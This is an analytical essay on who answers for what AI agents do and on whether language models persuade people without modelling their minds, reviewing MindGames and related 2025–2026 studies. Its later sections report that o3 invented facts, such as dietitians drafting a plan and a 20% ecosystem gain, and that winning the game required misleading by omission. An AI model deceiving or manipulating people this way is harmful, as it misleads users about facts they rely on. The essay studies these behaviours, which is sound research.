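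In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) object to searching for a property inside the machine that makes it an agent. Drawing on sociology, linguistic anthropology and the history of AI research, they argue that agency emerges from social interactions and can't be separated from accountability. Whether something counts as an agent can change with the observer and the legal setting. They also see a motive behind talk of AI agents, since a company that convinces the public its model acts by itself can shift blame to a neural network that nobody can hold accountable.

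A thermostat's reading turns on the heating no matter who is watching or what the law says, so Timaite and Castelle seem to go too far in implying that we can't tell whether a thermostat is an agent by examining it alone. Their view of blame is more convincing, because blame does depend on what people can reasonably expect of each other. Their suspicion of companies doesn't depend on their theory of agency.

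Cibralic and Mattingly distinguish finding someone responsible from holding someone responsible. They introduce the distinction to deal with the "responsibility gap", the problem that a sophisticated machine may cause harm when nobody had enough control over it to assume responsibility in the usual way. They argue that we first have to establish which agent is in fact responsible, and that holding someone to account is a separate step. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, we can find that the child did it and still expect the parents to pay. Similarly, someone could find that a program made a harmful trade and hold the bank to account for it.

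The distinction means we can't conclude that a company didn't do something just because its machine did, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. Someone who has lost money on a trade wants somebody to explain, apologise or pay, and learning that a program made the trade doesn't give them that. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, which cites Cibralic and Mattingly, places present systems in a "no-man's land". They are intelligent and pursue goals but aren't clearly competent to govern themselves as full participants in our moral practices. This makes it hard to hold either the systems or their makers responsible.

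### Who answers for what an AI agent does?

The CSET report treats this as a practical problem for courts. It came out in October 2024, following a workshop that May. Cibralic is one of its eighteen authors but not one of the five who organised the workshop, so the conclusions belong to the group. The agents available at the time performed poorly. One that the participants tried reserved the wrong book at the wrong library branch. Agents have improved greatly since then, which makes the legal questions more pressing.

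Toner and colleagues see why people might want to treat an AI agent as responsible, especially when it pursues a user's goal in a way the user couldn't have foreseen. But they don't recommend doing so, and they don't settle on one party who should always pay. They expect courts to apply much existing law. A company might be liable for negligence if it failed to take reasonable care, or for selling a defective product. American courts, however, have generally not held software companies liable for harm to users. Under strict liability, which mostly covers abnormally dangerous activities such as using explosives, a party can be liable even if it was careful.

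The law of agency offers another route. An employer may have to answer for what an employee does on the employer's behalf, and some lawyers would treat a user and an AI system in the same way. One co-author of the report has argued for this analogy, and another has expressed reservations. It is also often unclear whom the system is acting for. The user is the obvious candidate, but less so when the system does something very different from what the user intended. One suggestion at the workshop was to recognise several principals, such as the user, the app's developer and the model's developer, though their wishes may conflict.

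Timaite and Castelle fear that calling machines agents will protect companies. Toner and colleagues describe how it could do the opposite. Many legal standards depend on what someone knew or could have foreseen. If courts decide that AI systems have no mental states, no system can meet those standards, and on some readings of the law its user and developer then escape liability for what it did. Judges might therefore attribute a state of mind to the system, as they already do with corporations, to hold the people behind it liable. Several participants stressed that making an AI agent a party to a lawsuit doesn't mean treating it as a human being.

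The minimalist account only partly fits this approach. A court could ask what information a program had when it acted, which is close to what Cibralic and Mattingly mean by representation. The activity logs that Toner and colleagues discuss could help answer that question. But a guilty mind, or knowledge of wrongdoing, requires more than a reading that triggers a response. Toner and colleagues suspect that mental states may be one area where AI differs from earlier technology in kind and not just in degree, and they expect the law to need new concepts as well as creative use of the old ones.

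## Can a language model persuade people without modelling their minds?

Cibralic and five co-authors have studied whether a language model works out what someone knows and wants before it tries to change that person's mind. Their project began at the St Andrews summer institute and led to papers in July 2025 and February 2026. The models they tested showed little sign of working out what people knew and wanted, but the later model persuaded people anyway.

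### Predicting a mind and changing one

Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and other mental states. In a classic test's story, a girl called Sally puts a marble in a basket, and someone moves it to a box while she isn't looking. The person taking the test has to say where Sally will look for the marble. Anyone who answers "the basket" seems to understand that Sally falsely believes it is still there.

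But a test-taker can get the right answer without thinking about beliefs, by using the simple rule that people look for things where they last saw them. A language model's training text may also include many versions of the story. And test-takers don't have to find out what Sally believes by talking to her, or get her to look in the box.

Moore and colleagues wanted to test planning theory of mind, an idea they take from a 2022 article by Mark Ho, Rebecca Saxe and Fiery Cushman. It means using a causal understanding of someone's mental states to plan how to change those states during an interaction. For example, someone who wants a friend to go vegan would benefit from knowing whether the friend cares about animals, the climate or the time it takes to cook dinner. A persuader with planning theory of mind notices that this information is missing, asks for it, and picks an argument to suit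 the answer.

### How MindGames works

In MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals, on a subject such as ocean energy or whether a school should stop serving meat. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect three things, such as the school's budget, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and the target knows five. The target likes some of these effects and dislikes others, and scores each proposal by adding them up.

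Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. Based on what it knows, the target scores A at 0, B at 0 and C at 1, so it starts with C. The target doesn't know four other facts. One would add a point to A, one would take a point from C, and two would each add a point to B. If proposals tie, the target keeps the one it preferred first.

| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Choice |
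|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A's advantage | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, by the tie rule |
| A's advantage and C's drawback | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader therefore has to disclose A's advantage and C's drawback and say nothing about B. Praising A isn't enough, and telling the target everything leads them to choose B. Because the target's likes and dislikes change from game to game, no fixed script works every time.

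In the revealed condition, the persuader's screen shows what the target knows and wants. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to find out by asking.

A persuader who disclosed facts at random would seldom win. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two are ruinous and five make no difference. After *n* random disclosures, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

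The first part is the chance of avoiding both ruinous facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then disclosing both necessary ones. Six disclosures give the best overall chance, about 22% × 34%, or 7.5%. Moore and colleagues used a higher threshold of 10% in the first paper.

### Playing against a rational bot

In the first paper, the target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, gave no other information, accepted every fact it was told and was unaffected by rhetoric. The persuaders were 124 people and several language models, including o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Each persuader had eight messages of up to 300 characters to win each game.

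In the revealed condition, o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. In the hidden condition, people won 29%, significantly more than chance. People may have done no better when they could see the target's mind because the revealed screen gave them more to read, and a persuader might have to keep track of seventeen pieces of information. Moore and colleagues also reran the human games in the revealed condition later because of an error, so the two human figures aren't perfectly comparable.

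Moore and colleagues report conflicting figures for o1-preview's success rate in the hidden condition, and no table gives the rate. They report that the model gained 68 points when it could see the target's mental states, which implies a hidden rate of 10%. They also report that people beat it by 11 points, which implies 18%, and elsewhere they put the rate at 20%. The higher figures are more plausible. A rate of 10% would put the model 19 points behind people, and with about 200 games on each side, that gap would have produced a much smaller p-value than the 0.006 they report. Their test did not show that o1-preview beat the 10% threshold (p = 0.133), but at 18% it may have been doing a little better than chance.

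In the hidden condition, the models asked too few questions, and o1-preview disclosed too much. Its first message disclosed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. In about an eighth of its hidden games, o1-preview disclosed so much that the target bot permanently settled on its own best option. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%.

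Moore and colleagues then tried variants of the hidden condition, with only 20 games in each. A hint that the model could ask questions didn't help. When they showed o1-preview an example of a perfect game, it won 60% of the time, and when they made it choose its moves from a fixed menu that included asking, it won 80%. So o1-preview could use the answers once it had them but didn't habitually ask for them, which is a narrower failing than having no model of the other player.

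For the second paper, Moore and colleagues repeated the test with o3, a more advanced reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. It won 65% of revealed games and 6% of hidden ones. The human figures in this comparison come from the first paper, so they aren't a replication.

Moore and colleagues conclude that people and o3 have different styles of theory of mind. They think people treat mental states as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on associations between situations and strategies. They acknowledge that o3 might have failed for other reasons, such as poor planning over several steps or trouble keeping track of who knows what. The bot could also have caused the failure. Models learn from conversations in which people volunteer relevant information, but this bot never volunteered any. It also relied on GPT-4o to recognise disclosures, and GPT-4o missed 8 out of 34 in a sample that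 a person checked.

### Playing against people

In the second paper, Moore and colleagues also replaced the bot with human targets. In one experiment, the targets were assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing well by them. In another, they acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

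| Target | People, hidden | o3, hidden | People, revealed | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People playing assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Both differences between people and o3 were statistically significant when the target was the bot. When the targets were human, o3's lead was significant only in the revealed condition (p = 0.005 with assigned values and p = 0.013 with the targets' own). The rise in o3's success from 43% to 94% was significant, but the rise from 51% to 66% was not. Seeing the target's mental states never made a significant difference to human persuaders' success.

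The 94% is based on only 18 games, of which o3 won 17. Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the target's first choice didn't match the values they had assigned or estimated. This removed 182 games from the first experiment with human targets and 224 from the second, including 65 of the 83 that o3 completed in the revealed condition with people's own values. After a correction for testing several hypotheses at once, the p-value for o3's lead in that condition rises from 0.013 to 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

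If the dropped games are included, o3's lead over human persuaders among people with their own values becomes significant in both conditions, even after the correction. But its gain from being shown the target's mental states is no longer significant. The data therefore give stronger support to the claim that o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders than to the claim that it depended on being shown those mental states.

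In hidden games against people playing assigned values, o3 asked about the target's mental states 0.4 times per game and disclosed 4.4 facts, while human persuaders asked 1.6 times and disclosed 1.9. Moore and colleagues calculated that the rational bot, given the same facts, would have sided with the persuader in only 2% of these games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Both won in ways that would have failed against the bot, so the human persuaders weren't making much use of planning theory of mind either.

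Human targets are easier to persuade than the bot for several reasons. They say what they care about without being asked, which makes a hidden game more like a revealed one. When two proposals are equally good, they may choose the persuader's as a favour, whereas the bot sticks with its first choice. A persuader can also change what they value. The targets were not foolish, though, since in the games with assigned values they did better by those values 19% of the time than the bot would have, and they virtually never did worse.

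Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 won by flooding the conversation with information, but their statistics give this little support. When values were assigned, persuaders who disclosed more of the game's facts weren't significantly more successful, and those who wrote longer messages did worse once the analysis controlled for whether the persuader was o3. However, the count of disclosed facts covers only the nine in the game, and o3 added many claims of its own.

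### Does information do the persuading?

In a much larger project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) counted all the factual claims that persuaders made. They ran almost 19,000 conversations, most of them about British policy issues. Their models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both newer than o3. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare, but the AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

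The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

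These findings fit the idea that a persuader can change people's minds without a detailed model of the listener. Most human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, and their conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. But Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test theory of mind. A language model might choose its 37 claims by modelling the listener's mind, and counting the claims wouldn't reveal this.

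The advantage also extends to behaviour. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6, people gave Save the Children about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than after talking to professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither the AI's nor the fundraisers' effect on giving was detectable. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though the effect of human persuaders had disappeared by then.

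A smaller comparison supports the same conclusion, but it was less evenly matched. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots from four companies shifted views on immigration by 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for a video of a human advocate. The video lasted at most a minute and couldn't respond to viewers, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words in reply to what people said.

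### Are newer models better at theory of mind?

Newer models are clearly persuasive, but the evidence on their theory of mind is mixed. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models' answers about people's minds don't reliably predict how the models act, a problem known as the "knowing-doing gap".

The best evidence that the gap is closing comes from *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), which asked six models to give simulated characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, to make a guest believe wrongly that a clock is still in the cupboard, a model could send the guest out before removing the clock. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, though its success varied more across settings than theirs. The characters always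 obeyed and did nothing unprompted, so the model never had to ask them what they were thinking. The test is therefore closer to the revealed condition of MindGames, in which o1-preview and o3 already did well.

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each model played a person with a particular job. Suppose a gardener knows that the other player is a baker, but the baker knows nothing about the gardener. The gardener should choose the baking word, because the baker has no reason to think of gardens. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always got this right, while weaker models often mixed up what each player knew. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew.

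The most pessimistic results come from *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which put models in a simulated house where each had private information and could send few messages. None of seven models, including GPT-5.4, completed any hard task in all three attempts, yet on average they answered 45% of questions about their partners' knowledge correctly. Part of this gap is built in, because Juneja and colleagues generated the hard tasks largely from examples that leading models had failed. On the standard tasks, two Gemini models were better at completing the task than at answering the questions.

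So newer models are better at acting on other people's beliefs when they already have the relevant information. It is still unclear whether they have learned to seek it out, since none of these tests repeats the hidden condition and nobody appears to have rerun MindGames on a 2026 model. The problem may be easy to fix, because o1-preview did well in the menu experiment once asking was an explicit option. But the more advanced o3 won no more hidden games than o1-preview, so general progress may not be enough.

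### What can the game show about deception?

The first version of MindGames didn't let persuaders report false facts, but it rewarded them for misleading the target. A fully informed target would never choose the persuader's proposal, so the persuader had to reveal enough to make the target abandon its first choice while hiding the facts that would lead it to the best option. If withholding a relevant fact exploits someone's reasoning, then winning the game required manipulation.

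The game can therefore measure how well a model misleads by omission. In the hidden condition, o1-preview did this badly, mainly because it seldom asked what the target knew and wanted. The game can't show whether a model is inclined to mislead, because every persuader had instructions to win. A better test of inclination would let the persuader choose between winning and telling the target the whole truth, with no instruction to prefer either.

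With human targets, o3 invented information as well as omitting it. The game specified only that a proposal would raise, lower or not affect something. In one sample conversation about school lunches, o3 told the target that dietitians had helped to draft its preferred plan. In another, about ocean energy, it said that turbines would improve the ecosystem's health by about 20% and presented this as a fact missing from the target's summary. These inventions would fail Cibralic's test of information quality. The targets had some reason to trust them, because they had been instructed to listen to the other player when making their choice. Moore and colleagues don't report how often o3 made things up or whether human persuaders did it as much.

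People may be poor at noticing false claims. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false. False claims also persuaded people about as well as true ones. The researchers conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend more on the people who build and deploy the systems than on the audience.
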